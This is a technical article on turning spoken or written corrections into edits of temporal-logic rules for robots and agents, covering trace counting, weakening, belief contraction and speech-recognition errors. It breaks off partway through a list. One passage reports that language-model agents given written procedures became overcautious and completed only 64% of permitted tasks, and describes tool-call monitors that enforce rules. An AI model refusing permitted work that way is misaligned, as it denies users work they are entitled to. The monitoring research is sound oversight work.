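# Turning Spoken and Written Corrections into Changes to Temporal-Logic Rules

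## Rules in temporal logic and the corrections people make to them

A robot or software agent can store the rules it must obey as formulas in temporal logic, a family of formal languages for stating what must always, never or eventually happen. People sometimes object, in ordinary speech or writing, to what the agent does, and the problem is to turn their objections into the right changes to the formulas.

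Suppose a home robot is vacuuming near a child, and a parent says, "never do that near children". This is a correction, a spoken or written utterance that objects to a behaviour or a rule and asks for it to change. The parent wants a new norm, which is a rule the agent must obey. All the norms in force at one time make up the agent's rule set, and any change to that set is an edit.

### Traces and operators

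A norm needs atomic propositions, basic statements that are true or false at each moment. Three are enough here: v (the robot is vacuuming), c (a child is near) and a (an adult is present). The robot controls v. It can only detect c and a. A trace is a sequence of steps recording which propositions hold at each, and the afternoon in the living room might produce this one:

| Step | v | c | a | What happens |
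|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | false | false | The robot vacuums alone |
| 1 | true | true | false | A child wanders in |
| 2 | false | true | false | The robot stops |
| 3 | true | true | true | An adult sits down and the robot resumes |
| 4 | true | false | true | The child leaves |

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a logic of such sequences. It joins propositions with ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and → (if, then), and adds operators for time:

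- G (always): G¬v means that the robot never vacuums.
- F (eventually): F a means that an adult is present at some step.
- X (next): G(c → X¬v) means that whenever a child is near, the robot is not vacuuming one step later.
- U (until): ¬v U a means that the robot does not vacuum until an adult is present.

U is stricter than the English word "until". The formula φ U ψ is true at the current step if ψ holds at that step or a later one, and φ holds at every step from the current one until then. So ¬v U a fails if no adult ever comes, even if the robot stays off all day. F and G are defined from U, with Fφ short for "true U φ" and Gφ short for ¬F¬φ.

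The parent's rule is now G¬(v∧c), which means that at no step is the robot vacuuming while a child is near. The trace in the table breaks it at steps 1 and 3. With the negation outside, ¬G(v∧c) requires only one step at which the robot is not vacuuming near a child, and almost any afternoon would satisfy that. The same mistake appears in a specialist tutorial, *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026), which gives ¬G epoxy instead of G¬epoxy for a robot that must avoid an epoxy floor.

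A designer must also decide what counts as a step. Tumova and colleagues start a new step whenever a proposition changes its truth value, and note that others sample the world at fixed intervals. The choice doesn't affect G¬(v∧c), but it greatly affects any rule containing X, since "next" may be a tenth of a second away or ten minutes away.

### Distances, deadlines and runs that end

The proposition c doesn't state what distance counts as near. Signal temporal logic (STL) can put that distance in the rule, because its basic statements compare a measured quantity with a threshold. Its operators can also carry time intervals. If d is the distance in metres to the nearest child, then G(d ≥ 2) requires the robot to stay at least two metres away, and F[0,5](¬v) requires it to be off at some moment in the next five seconds. An STL formula also has a robustness, a number that measures by how much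 a run satisfies or breaks the rule. For G(d ≥ 2), the robustness is the smallest value of d − 2 over the run, so a closest approach of 1.4 metres gives −0.6. The extra detail makes automated reasoning harder. Tumova and colleagues point out that verification and synthesis are generally decidable for LTL and generally undecidable for STL. STL also needs more information from the correction, since "Never do that near children" doesn't specify a threshold.

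Standard LTL describes traces that never end, but a vacuuming job ends. LTLf, the version for finite traces, keeps the same symbols but changes what some of them mean. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013) explain the differences in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. On an infinite trace, GF followed by "the robot is at its charger" means that the robot returns to the charger again and again. On a finite trace, GF and FG both mean only that the robot is there at the last step. The conditional form G(ψ → Fφ) still means that each ψ requires a φ at the same step or later. Xφ, however, is false at the last step whatever φ is, so the rule G(c → X¬v) would count as broken whenever the job ends with a child in the room, even if the robot has done nothing wrong. This can be fixed by replacing X with a weak next, which *Time to Reason* (2026) defines as true if there is no next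 step or if φ holds at the next step. The ban G¬(v∧c) does not use X, so it needs no change.

### Why write norms as formulas

One alternative is to let the agent learn its values from examples. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, argue against relying on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from how they behave. They imagine an agent in a shop with a trinket that costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to the agent. The penalty for being caught shoplifting is 100. Stealing then has a higher expected value than buying whenever the chance of being caught is below 30 percent, and a second agent that learns from the first will learn to steal. Their more basic objection is that such a system has no explicit rule that a person could find and change after a mistake. They also want people to be able to correct a system while it is still acting.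 Their argument rests on a constructed example and does not show that explicit rules work any better in practice.

Proponents of explicit temporal rules claim that people can inspect them, programs can check them, and monitors can enforce them. In *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors*, Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019) demonstrated inspection by building a simulated shopping robot that lists its rules on request and names the ones it has broken. They repeat the common argument that temporal logic can capture complex goals and still be interpretable, but they did not test it on users.

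The claim that rules can be checked is the most secure, because it rests on mathematics. A program can decide whether at least one trace satisfies a set of LTL or LTLf formulas. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so the worst cases can take a lot of computation, but the program can always reach an answer. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) lists other uses of the same formulas: a planner can produce behaviour from them, and a model checker can test whether a design satisfies them.

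Any LTLf formula compiles into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads the trace one step at a time. The automaton for G¬(v∧c) needs two states, "no violation so far" and "violated", and a monitor can enforce the rule by refusing any action that would lead to "violated". *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes monitors placed between language-model agents and the software tools they call. The monitors were tested in seven customer-service domains, on both tasks that the written procedures permitted and tasks that they forbade. The unguarded agent completed 91% of the permitted tasks but held back on only 32% of the forbidden ones. With the procedures in its prompt, it held back on 94% of the forbidden tasks but became so cautious that it completed only 64% of the permitted ones. With the monitors, it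 completed 90% of the permitted tasks and held back on 98% of the forbidden ones. When a weaker model was used, the prompted agent held back on only 45% of the forbidden tasks, while the monitored agent still held back on 98%.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) reports full conformance on several benchmarks for a system that applies temporal rules while the model is generating its output. Conformance here means that the output satisfies the formulas as written, so a monitor will enforce a mistranslated rule just as strictly as a correct one. A monitor also can't enforce a rule whose conditions it can't detect. For example, G¬(v∧c) can't be enforced on a robot that doesn't recognise children. For one benchmark, Xiao and colleagues kept the 37 policy rules that a program could decide from the tool calls alone and left out those that depended on facts in a database.

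*Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) gives reasons why LTL might be unable to represent real-life norms. Alechina (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replies that the problem comes from one translation, which reads "obligatory" as "always true" and "permitted" as "eventually true". She instead specifies which situations are violations, including violations that a later act compensates for, and no paradox arises.

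Alechina's diagnosis fits the vacuuming case well. Suppose the parent adds, "you may if an adult is there". Reading "may" as "eventually" gives F(v∧c∧a), which would oblige the robot to vacuum beside a child at some point, when the parent only meant to allow it. LTL describes the run that actually happens and cannot state that some other run would have been acceptable. A permission therefore appears in the rule set as a missing or loosened ban, and the word "may" calls for editing an existing formula.

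### Translating a requirement and applying a correction

Most work on translating language into temporal logic starts from fresh requirements, which an engineer or user writes before the robot acts. Even these are hard to translate. Menghi and colleagues give the example "the robot shall visit the kitchen and the office", which may or may not imply an order. If it does, an expert might write F(kitchen ∧ F office), but this formula still lets the robot visit the office first. Preventing that requires a second clause, ¬office U kitchen. The same researchers built a catalogue of 22 patterns with ready-made formulas from 245 such requirements in the robotics literature. However, a fresh requirement is more or less complete in itself, and translating it produces a formula to add.

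A correction presupposes a recent behaviour, and usually some rules already in force. *Interactive task learning via embodied corrective feedback* (Appelgren and Lascarides, 2020) studies a simulated agent that stacks coloured blocks and is told things like "No, red blocks should be on blue blocks" when it breaks a rule. Instructions and descriptions fit the scene in front of the speaker, but a correction conflicts with it by denying part of what the agent has just done. If the teacher says "No, that should be a blue block", the agent should conclude that the block is not blue. A learner that treated the sentence as a description would instead take the block as an example of "blue".

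The conflict is useful evidence. "Never do that near children" implies that the robot was just vacuuming and that a child was near. If the robot's detector had reported c as false, the correction is a reason to think that the detector missed the child. Appelgren and Lascarides assume that the teacher is always right, but a household robot cannot assume this. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) describes a system that treats a correction as a hypothesis until the agent's observations support it, contradict it, or give the agent something to check. That approach suits the parent's implied claim that a child was near better than it suits the parent's wish that the robot not vacuum near children, which no observation can refute.

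People also leave information out of their corrections. In a later experiment, described in *Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections*, Appelgren and Lascarides (2023) had the teacher say things like "no, do it quickly" without naming the feature of the situation that called for speed. If the object was a red square, the rule might concern red things, squares, or only red squares, and the learner cannot tell which from a single correction. The robot would have the same difficulty if the parent had just called out "not now!" The parent might be objecting to vacuuming near children, to vacuuming near children with no adult present, or to the noise during somebody's phone call, for which the robot has no proposition.

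Corrections also differ in the kind of change they request. Kasenberg and colleagues' shopping robot adds a norm when told "you must not leave the store" and deletes it when told "you may leave the store". The user has to specify exactly which norm to remove, and people seldom speak that precisely about rules they cannot see. "You may if an adult is there" matches no stored rule word for word, and the parent wants the ban loosened rather than deleted. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) handles this by using the order of the statements. A later permission adds an exception to an earlier ban that covers it, and a later ban overrides an earlier permission that falls within it, so the same two sentences can produce different rules depending on which came first.

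There is some direct evidence that corrections are harder to interpret than new commands. In *Context-Aware Language Understanding in Human-Robot Dialogue with LLMs*, Stoyanchev, Farag and colleagues (2026) collected 484 typed utterances to a simulated household robot and had language models turn each into a sequence of robot actions, rather than temporal-logic rules. One model, gpt-5-mini, matched the reference answer exactly for 74% of new commands given after a successful task, 50% of utterances that interrupted a task in progress, and 42% of those that followed a failed action partway through a task. The last two groups contained only 39 and 38 utterances. The comparison may also exaggerate the gap, because most reference answers for the new commands were a related model's output that a human expert had accepted, whereas the researchers checked every answer in the other two groups by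 hand.

In the experiment, the model's accuracy on interruptions rose from 24% to 50% when it could answer "continue the old plan from here" instead of writing out every remaining action. A translator that writes only the edit, rather than the whole rule set again, may improve in the same way, though the experiment did not test this.

### From utterance to changed rule set

Turning the parent's words into a changed rule set takes six stages. Recognition turns speech into words, and typed corrections skip this stage. Grounding links the words to things the robot can detect or control, so that "that" becomes v and "near children" becomes c. Translation, by a grammar-based parser or a language model, maps the sentence to a formula such as G¬(v∧c), or to the removal or loosening of an existing formula. If more than one reading remains, the system asks the parent for clarification. Reconciliation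 compares the proposed edit with the existing rules and the robot's tasks, which may include cleaning this room every afternoon while the children are home. In confirmation, the system restates the new rule in ordinary language, which is called back-translation, and the parent accepts or rejects it. The parent may also go back and revise the request. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026), which back-translates STL formulas, allows for this case, where the formula matches the request but the request itself needs to change. For example, a parent who hears "the robot will never vacuum while a child is near" may realize only then that the robot could not vacuum at all, because the house has three children and no empty rooms.

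## What adding, removing or weakening a formula does

A rule set permits a trace if the trace satisfies every formula in the set. The effect of an edit is therefore how it changes which traces are permitted. G¬(v∧c), ¬F(v∧c) and G(c → ¬v) are written differently but permit the same traces, so they are the same rule.

### Counting permitted traces

The vacuuming example is small enough that every trace can be counted. The propositions v, c and a can each be true or false, which gives 2³ = 8 combinations at each step and 8³ = 512 three-step traces. A rule of the form G(…), with no temporal operator inside the brackets, applies to each step separately, so if it allows n combinations at one step, it allows n³ three-step traces.

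| Rule | Combinations it rules out at each step | Allowed per step | Traces permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| G¬v (never vacuum) | the four with v | 4 | 4³ = 64 |
| G¬(v∧c) (never vacuum near a child) | the two with v and c | 6 | 6³ = 216 |
| G((v∧c) → a) (only if an adult is present) | the one with v and c but not a | 7 | 7³ = 343 |
| No rule | none | 8 | 8³ = 512 |

Each rule permits everything that the rule above it permits, and more. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) defines φ' as weaker than φ if the traces of φ' include all the traces of φ and at least one other. This means that φ implies φ', but not vice versa. Moving up the table strengthens the rule.

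The ban G¬(v∧c) forbids 296 traces. Replacing it with the exception G((v∧c) → a) permits 127 of them. Deleting the ban permits all 296, including 169 in which the robot vacuums at some step beside a child with no adult present. A parent who says "you may if an adult is there" wants to permit only the 127.

Adding a formula intersects two sets of traces. The new rule set permits only what both the old set and the new formula permit, so an addition can never allow anything new. Suppose a translator correctly turns the parent's permission into G((v∧c) → a) but appends it to a rule set that already contains G¬(v∧c). The count of permitted traces stays at 216 because the old ban still applies, so the translator has to replace the ban with the exception.

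Some edits neither weaken nor strengthen the rule. Suppose the parent says "I meant dogs, not children", and d stands for "a dog is near". Over v, c and d, the old rule G¬(v∧c) and the new rule G¬(v∧d) each permit 216 traces, but they have only 125 in common. The edit forbids 91 traces that the old rule permitted and permits 91 that it forbade, so it is both a removal and an addition.

### Why deleting a rule can change nothing

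Suppose the rule set contains both G¬v, left over from a week when the baby was ill, and G¬(v∧c). Together they permit 64 traces, the same as G¬v alone, because a robot that never vacuums also never vacuums near a child. Deleting the redundant G¬(v∧c) or weakening it to G((v∧c) → a) still leaves 64 traces. So when the parent grants a permission and the system edits the formula that best matches the parent's words, the robot still can't vacuum.

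The test for a permission must therefore cover the whole rule set. After the correction "you may if an adult is there", at least one permitted trace must contain a step at which v, c and a are all true. A program can test this by checking whether the edited rule set is satisfiable together with F(v∧c∧a). Here it is not, so the system can conclude that some other formula is blocking the permission.

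Passing the test is necessary but not enough, since an empty rule set passes too. A second check catches edits that remove too much. The edited rule set together with F(v∧c∧¬a) should have no satisfying trace, because the parent never agreed to vacuuming beside an unattended child. Adding the exception passes both checks, but deleting the rule outright fails the second.

### Permissions as contraction

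Since the 1980s, logicians have studied a closely related problem called belief contraction, which means giving up a belief while keeping as many others as possible. The standard framework, AGM (named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson), represents beliefs as a theory, a set of formulas that contains all its own logical consequences. *Effective AGM Belief Contraction* (Klumpp and Ribeiro, 2024) applies this framework to LTL. A contraction takes a theory and an unwanted formula φ, and returns a part of the theory that does not entail φ.

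For the parent's permission, φ is G¬(v∧c∧a), "the robot never vacuums near a child while an adult is present". Neither of the two bans states this, but each entails it, so contraction has to change both. Contraction avoids the redundancy problem because it removes a consequence, whichever formulas entail it.

AGM sets out postulates that a reasonable contraction should satisfy, and several of them have a plain meaning for rules:

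- Success: the result doesn't entail φ, unless φ is a tautology. This is the permission test above.
- Inclusion: the result contains no new beliefs, so granting a permission never forbids anything.
- Vacuity: if the theory didn't entail φ in the first place, nothing changes. A permission to do what the robot may already do leaves the rules alone.
- Recovery: adding φ back restores all the original beliefs.

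In a rule set with only the ban G¬(v∧c), weakening the ban to the exception satisfies recovery, but deleting it doesn't. If we weaken the ban and then add φ back, the rules permit the original 216 traces. If we delete the ban and then add φ back, they permit 343, because φ doesn't restore the protection of unattended children.

Gaißer, Klumpp and Ribeiro (2026), in *Constructive Preference Relations*, describe contraction in LTL as adding some traces that violate φ to the permitted ones. Of the 512 traces, 169 violate φ, and the postulates listed here still accept any non-empty selection from them. Adding all 169 to the 216 that the ban permits gives 385 traces. In 42 of these, the robot also vacuums beside an unattended child at another step, and leaving those 42 out gives the exception.

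In the theory, a preference relation determines the selection by ranking traces by plausibility. For traces of fixed length, the result is always computable because only finitely many different rules exist. For the infinite traces of standard LTL, Klumpp and Ribeiro proved that some contractions that satisfy every postulate are uncomputable, but they also found a large class that is computable. Gaißer and colleagues then proved that no program can decide, for every preference relation written as an automaton, whether the relation guarantees success. They therefore build relations that guarantee success by design, some of them from measures of distance between traces. A system for corrections could use these constructions, but someone would still have to decide which traces a parent finds more acceptable.

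Recovery also gives a strange result when G¬v is in force. Recovery requires every trace that a contraction adds to violate φ, so each must contain a step at which the robot vacuums near a supervised child. The contraction can't add a job in which the robot only vacuums an empty house. One rule that fits the postulates is G(v → (c∧a)), which permits 125 traces and allows vacuuming only when a child and an adult are both in the room, which no parent would mean. Removing G¬v and keeping the exception is more sensible, but it violates recovery.

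This is a reason to treat the robot's rules as a list of formulas instead of a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* calls such a list a belief base, a set that need not contain its own consequences. It describes recovery as one of the most debated topics in the field, and says that recovery holds in AGM but fails in closely related models that use belief bases. Whether the general ban G¬v should give way at all depends on which norm prevails, a question for reconciliation.

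### Ways to weaken a rule

The parent's exception weakens a rule by adding a condition. *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) weakens a rule for a radiation therapy machine in the same way. In X-ray mode the machine needs a spreader in front of its beam to prevent an overdose, so the rule is G(XrayMode → SpreaderIn). This is too strict while the machine is switching out of X-ray mode, when a missing spreader does no harm as long as the beam is off. The weaker rule is G((XrayMode ∧ Fired) → SpreaderIn). Likewise, the vacuuming ban G(c → ¬v) becomes G((c∧¬a) → ¬v). An engineer can instead add an alternative on the right, as in G(c → (¬v∨a)), which allows the same 343 traces.

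Replacing G with F weakens the rule far more. F¬(v∧c) requires only one step without vacuuming near a child, so it permits 504 of the 512 traces, all except the eight in which the robot vacuums near a child at every step.

GF is a milder replacement for rules about systems that keep running. Georgescu and colleagues use it for an arbiter, a circuit that gives two components access to a shared bus on a chip. The designers assumed that nobody ever locks the bus, written G(active). When somebody did lock it, an earlier repair method dropped this assumption. To keep the specification realizable, it also dropped the guarantee that no component gets access while the bus is locked. Two weaker assumptions would have kept every guarantee. One is GF(active), meaning that the bus always becomes active again. The other is G((g1∨g2) → active), where g1 and g2 each mean that one of the components has access,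 so the bus can be locked only when neither does. The earlier method accepted the first repair that worked and did not try GF.

Metric temporal logic, which is LTL with time intervals on its operators, offers two more ways to weaken a formula. Andrew, Dennis and colleagues (2026) prove in *Counterexample-Guided Interval Weakening* that a formula becomes weaker when the end of an F interval moves later or the end of a G interval moves earlier. The vacuuming traces show both effects. F[0,1]a, "an adult is present at step 0 or 1", permits 384 traces, and F[0,2]a permits 448. G[0,2]¬v permits 64, and G[0,1]¬v, which lets the robot vacuum at the last step, permits 128. One of the paper's practical examples is a ventilator that must stay on for 120 minutes after a power failure. If a worn battery can't last that long, a guarantee of 90 minutes is weaker but still useful.

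### Negation and implication reverse the effect

All these changes can tighten a rule instead of loosening it if the part that changes is inside a negation. The formula ¬F[0,1](v∧c) forbids vacuuming near a child during the first two steps and permits 6 × 6 × 8 = 288 traces. Widening the interval to [0,2] weakened F[0,1]a, but it strengthens this rule. The F part becomes easier to satisfy, so its negation becomes harder to satisfy, and the count falls to 216.

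The effect of weakening part of a formula depends on that part's polarity. Andrew and colleagues prove that weakening a part weakens the whole formula as long as no negation applies to that part. One negation reverses the effect, and two cancel out. The left side of an implication counts as negated, because φ → ψ is short for ¬φ ∨ ψ. Changing G(c → ¬v) to G(c∧¬a → ¬v) therefore loosens the ban, even though c∧¬a is a stricter condition than c.

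Translating everyday speech literally can easily loosen a rule that the speaker wanted to tighten. Suppose the rule is G(c → ¬v) and the parent says "and dogs". The parent means G((c∨d) → ¬v), which bans vacuuming when a child or a dog is near. Over v, c and d, this reduces the number of permitted traces from 216 to 125. A translator that copies the English "and" would write G((c∧d) → ¬v), which bans vacuuming only when a child and a dog are both near and permits 343 traces.

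A program can catch this error without interpreting the sentence more accurately, as long as it can tell whether the sentence is a prohibition or a permission. A prohibition should never allow a trace that was previously forbidden, so the program can check that the new rule set implies the old one. A permission should never forbid a trace that was previously allowed, so there the program can check that the old rule set implies the new one.

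Polarity also explains why the bus arbiter could not keep all its guarantees with no assumption left about the lock. The arbiter must meet its guarantees if the assumptions hold, so the assumptions are on the left of an implication. When an assumption is weakened, the system has to do more, because it must keep the same guarantees in more circumstances.

### Moving a deadline while the robot works

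Gundana and Kress-Gazit (2023), in *Online Modifications for Event-based Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, let a user change STL rules during a task in four ways: joining a new formula to the old one with "and", joining one with "or", replacing a condition on a measured quantity, and replacing the bounds of a time interval. "And" strengthens the specification and "or" weakens it. The effect of a replacement depends on the values and on polarity.

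In the demonstration, a Stretch, a wheeled robot with one arm, had to collect objects and carry them to a depot. One of its rules, G(pick → F[0,30](dist < 1)), gave it 30 seconds after a pick-up signal to come within one unit of distance of the object. In one run it started too far away, and the system warned that it would miss the deadline. The user changed 30 to 45, which gave the robot enough time. This weakened the rule because the interval belongs to an F on the right of the implication, with no negation above it. The same change would tighten a rule such as G(F[0,30]c → ¬v), which stops the vacuuming if a child will arrive within 30 seconds.

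The deadline edit took 0.005 seconds, compared with about 0.14 seconds for the robot to compute each control step. Switching to a different object took 0.009 seconds. Adding a rule to avoid two cones took 0.23 seconds, because the system had to build an automaton for the new formula and combine it with the old one. Offering a second depot with "or" took about 3.75 seconds, because the alternative was a complete copy of the original task and needed its own automaton. Changing a number inside an existing formula is therefore much faster than adding a formula, at least in this design. The timings come from single demonstrations, and they don't include translating sentences into formulas, because the user gave the edits as formulas.

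An edit during a task can affect only the steps still to come. If the robot had to visit a room between seconds 5 and 15 and has already done so, changing which room it must visit has no effect. Gundana and Kress-Gazit's system detects this, tells the user, and suggests adding the new room as a separate task. During a task, the permission test should likewise account for the steps already taken, by checking whether some continuation of the trace so far contains the permitted behaviour.

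### Choosing the smallest edit

Many edits will usually satisfy a correction. A natural way to choose among them is to pick the one that changes the least, but it is hard to decide which kind of change to measure.

Zhang and colleagues measure a change by how much it alters the text of the formula. Their program, ATLAS, receives example traces marked as acceptable or unacceptable and searches for a formula that separates them. To repair an existing formula, it represents the formula as a tree, with each operator linked to the parts it applies to. It keeps as many of the old links as it can, then makes the formula as short as possible. In one example, a robot arm has the rule F(green) ∧ G(¬red), which means it must reach a green region and avoid a red one. Given demonstrations that also visit a blue region, ATLAS adds F(blue) and leaves the rest unchanged.

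On 20 repair problems of this kind, ATLAS found an expected formula every time, in 37 seconds on average. Of two earlier learning programs, which could not express the preference for small changes, one solved a single problem and the other solved none. For a separate set of 78 weakening problems, the researchers prescribed the shape of the weakened formula instead of minimising edit distance. ATLAS solved 53 of these within the limit of three minutes per problem, while the other programs solved 30 and 11. The researchers generated the traces at random and knew the right formulas in advance. Each repair problem came with 4 to 16 example traces and each weakening problem with 20 to 200, whereas a parent who objects to one behaviour supplies one trace and a sentence.

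With so few examples, the smallest change to the text can be badly wrong. All the following replacements for G¬(v∧c) pass the basic permission test, since each permits some trace with v∧c∧a:

| Replacement | Change to the text | Traces permitted | Can the robot vacuum near an unattended child? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬G¬(v∧c) | one symbol added | 296 | yes |
| FG¬(v∧c) | one symbol added | 384 | yes |
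| F¬(v∧c) | one symbol replaced | 504 | yes |
| G¬(v∧c∧¬a) | three symbols added | 343 | no |

The last row is the exception that the parent meant, and it needs the largest change. ATLAS's measure would rank the first two rows highest, because they keep the old tree whole and add a single symbol. But ¬G¬(v∧c) requires the robot to vacuum near a child at some point, and FG¬(v∧c) restricts only the last step of a finite job. In the robot's recorded afternoon trace from the living room, it vacuums near an unattended child at step 1. Marking that trace as unacceptable eliminates the first three rows, although other unwanted formulas would remain.

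Textual measures have a more general weakness. *Query Repairs* (2025) notes that renaming a variable in a database query changes a simple edit distance but not the query's meaning. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that ATLAS can optimise only the form of a formula, not the set of behaviours it allows.

Measuring an edit by the traces it adds instead leads to the opposite mistake. The smallest weakening that passes the permission test adds one trace to the ban's 216. Such a rule would let the robot vacuum near a supervised child in only one particular sequence of three steps. The parent's exception adds 127 traces, so it is not the smallest edit by either measure. The phrase "if an adult is there" identifies it, since that condition applies to every step alike.

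For time limits, the smallest change is easier to define. Andrew and colleagues start with a model of a system and a formula that the system violates. A model checker finds a trace that breaks the formula, and the algorithm moves the end of one chosen interval just far enough for the formula to hold on that trace. These two steps repeat until the model checker finds no more violations. Andrew and colleagues prove that the algorithm either finds the strictest version of the interval that the system satisfies or shows that no version works.

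They tried it on a model of a foraging robot that was supposed to return to its resting place within 3 time units. At first no deadline worked, because the model allowed the robot to search for food forever. After they added a battery that forces it home, the algorithm reached a deadline of 20 in four rounds. They also examined 419 written requirements from eight projects, including a ventilator and a drone. By their table's total, 124 had an interval that the method could weaken (their text gives 127). The method adjusts only the later end of one interval at a time, and the user must choose the interval. It also can't help with a plain "always" rule such as the vacuuming ban, because giving that rule an early end would expose unattended children as well as supervised ones.

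Even a provably smallest extension is based on what the system can do, which may not be what the user wants. If the Stretch could always reach its object in 33 seconds, the method would change the limit from 30 to 33. A user who says "give it more time" might want that minimum or a comfortable margin, and the user in the demonstration chose 45 seconds.

Where a rule has two intervals, somebody must also decide which one to change. Malik (2026), in *A Geometric Decision Procedure for STL Feasibility and Repair*, describes a robot that must reach a region within 2 seconds and stay there for 8. It can't arrive before 3.75 seconds, so the deadline has to move by at least 1.75 seconds. A standard optimisation method shortened the stay to 6.2 seconds and delayed its start. This isn't strictly a weakening, because a robot that occupied the region from second 0 to second 8 and then left would satisfy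 the old rule and break the new one. Malik's method kept the full 8 seconds but extended the deadline by 14.6 seconds, far more than necessary. The same original formula could come from an operator who needs all 8 seconds to film something in the region, or from one who is clearing a corridor and cares only about the arrival time.

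## Recognising a spoken correction and working out what its words refer to

The edits in the previous section assumed that the correction's meaning was known, but a robot has only a recording of the parent's voice to start with. It has to transcribe the words, work out whether they revise something the parent said earlier, and link them to things it can detect or control. A mistake in any of these steps can produce a well-formed formula for the wrong rule.

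### Losing the word "never"

Suppose the parent says "never do that near children" and the speech recogniser, which turns speech into text, misses "never". A translator could reasonably turn the resulting transcript, "do that near children", into F(v∧c), which requires the robot to vacuum near a child at least once. That formula permits exactly the traces the parent wanted to forbid.

A system can easily miss the opening words of a spoken correction. *VoicePilot* (2024), a study of spoken commands to a feeding robot, lists some commands without their first few words because participants began speaking before the beep that followed the robot's wake-up phrase. *VoiceAlign* (2026) examined four older voice-control systems and found that after a long enough pause, they discard the unfinished command and often treat whatever follows as a new one. If a parent says "you must never", hesitates, and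 then says "vacuum near children", such a system could treat this as an order to vacuum near children.

Word error rate, the usual measure of a recogniser, doesn't reveal such reversals. It is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken, so a lost "never" counts the same as a lost "the". *SITAR* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "depart at fifteen" becoming "depart at fifty", where one wrong word changes the departure time. Its alternative measure grades errors by whether they change only the wording, how a listener understands the message, or the final outcome. On one standard set of recordings, a recogniser with a word error rate of 2.9% did worse on this measure than another with 4.0%. The measure is approximate, and ranked pairs of transcripts in the same order as human-reviewed labels in 84% of comparisons.

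The closest measurement of how often speech recognisers miss the word "not" comes from German survey interviews. *InterView-C* (Schrottenbacher, Hammerla and colleagues, 2026) compared the output of nine recognisers with hand-corrected transcripts of 27 interviews recorded through virtual-reality headsets. When software first cut the recordings into stretches of speech, the recognisers caught between 87% and 93% of negation words such as *nicht* (not) and *nie* (never). How the audio was prepared mattered more than which recogniser was used. Whisper large-v3, a widely used model, caught 93% of the negation words in the cut recordings but only 76% in whole ones, where long silences led it to insert passages that nobody had spoken.

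The recognisers did especially badly on short utterances. They missed 13–23% of one-word lines, and one of them missed up to 30%. Most of these lines were "yes", "no" or a point on a rating scale. On cut-up speech, the recognisers missed at most 1% of lines with ten or more words. They are therefore more likely to miss a parent's shouted "no!" than a full sentence explaining the problem. They also caught only 73–87% of number words on cut-up speech, which matters for a rule such as "stay two metres away".

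These speakers wore headsets and talked in turn, while a home robot may have to listen across a room with its own vacuum running. Good benchmark scores are weak evidence that a recogniser will work well in practice. Pekarek-Rosin, Gachot and colleagues (2025) found in *Talking to Robots* that recognisers with similar scores on standard tests performed very differently in conditions that matter for robots. In *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That* by Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues (2026), 15 speech models got an average of 44% of spoken American street names wrong.

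No published study appears to measure how often recognition errors change the resulting temporal-logic formula. The German figures give only a rough idea, because losing a negation word doesn't always reverse the rule. For example, if "never" is lost from "no, never do that", the remaining "no" still signals an objection.

Some of these errors would also get past the check from the previous section, in which a program confirms that a prohibition allows nothing new and a permission forbids nothing new. If the recogniser drops "not" from "you may not vacuum while the baby is asleep", the system will take the sentence for a permission and apply the wrong test. The situation is a better guide, since "Do that near children" is an odd thing to say to a robot that is already vacuuming near a child. The system could therefore treat the transcript as doubtful and ask. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for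 Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) includes a measure of how consistently a voice agent asks for confirmation when it should, for example when the recogniser's confidence is low. However, if the microphone opened too late to record "never", the recogniser may report high confidence in the remaining words.

### Slips and revisions

Even a perfect transcript can contain the speaker's own mistakes. In "get me the red, uhm, no the blue box", the speaker corrects a slip mid-sentence. This is a single request, so a parser can delete "red, uhm, no" before interpreting the rest. Similarly, "never vacuum near the dogs, uh, no, the children" should produce only the rule G¬(v∧c), and no rule about dogs should enter the rule set.

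In *Do this instead*, Thierauf, Thielstrom and colleagues (2022) study a different case, in which the speaker finishes one instruction and then revises it with another. Their example is "pick up a box from the white table", followed by "actually, pick up a box from the blue table". Both sentences are complete and contain no slip, so only "actually" shows that the second replaces the first, and without it a listener would pick up a box from each table.

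In spoken rules, a cue word such as "actually" can determine whether the system adds a formula or replaces one. Suppose a parent says "never vacuum near dogs" and then "actually, never vacuum near children". If the system replaces the first rule, it keeps only G¬(v∧c), where v means "the robot is vacuuming" and c means "a child is near". If it misses "actually", it also keeps G¬(v∧d), where d means "a dog is near". The parent may not notice the leftover rule for some time, because it only makes the robot more cautious.

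Thierauf and colleagues took their cue words from an earlier analysis of problem-solving dialogues, which contained 671 restarted sentences and 1,128 words or phrases that signalled a repair. They kept the cues that often accompany a restart: "no", "sorry", "I'm sorry", "wait", "excuse me", "oops", "I mean", "that is", "well", "actually" and "I guess". They acknowledge that people also revise instructions without any of these words, and their system misses such revisions.

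"No" is the most difficult cue for a system that handles rules because it can introduce a repair, as in "no, the blue box", or express a negation, as in "no vacuuming near children". A program that mistakes the negation for part of a slip and deletes it could turn a ban into a request. An "uhm" just before "no" would suggest a repair, but speech recognisers tend to leave out such sounds. In the German interviews, only one recogniser transcribed most of them, and the others transcribed at most 30%.

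### How a robot replaces or undoes an instruction

Thierauf and colleagues built their method into DIARC, a robot control system that combines language understanding, planning and action. A spoken revision goes through these steps:

1. A speech recogniser produces the words and a parser turns them into a logical form, linking expressions such as "it" and "the block" to particular objects.
2. The system looks for a cue word at the beginning or end of the utterance.
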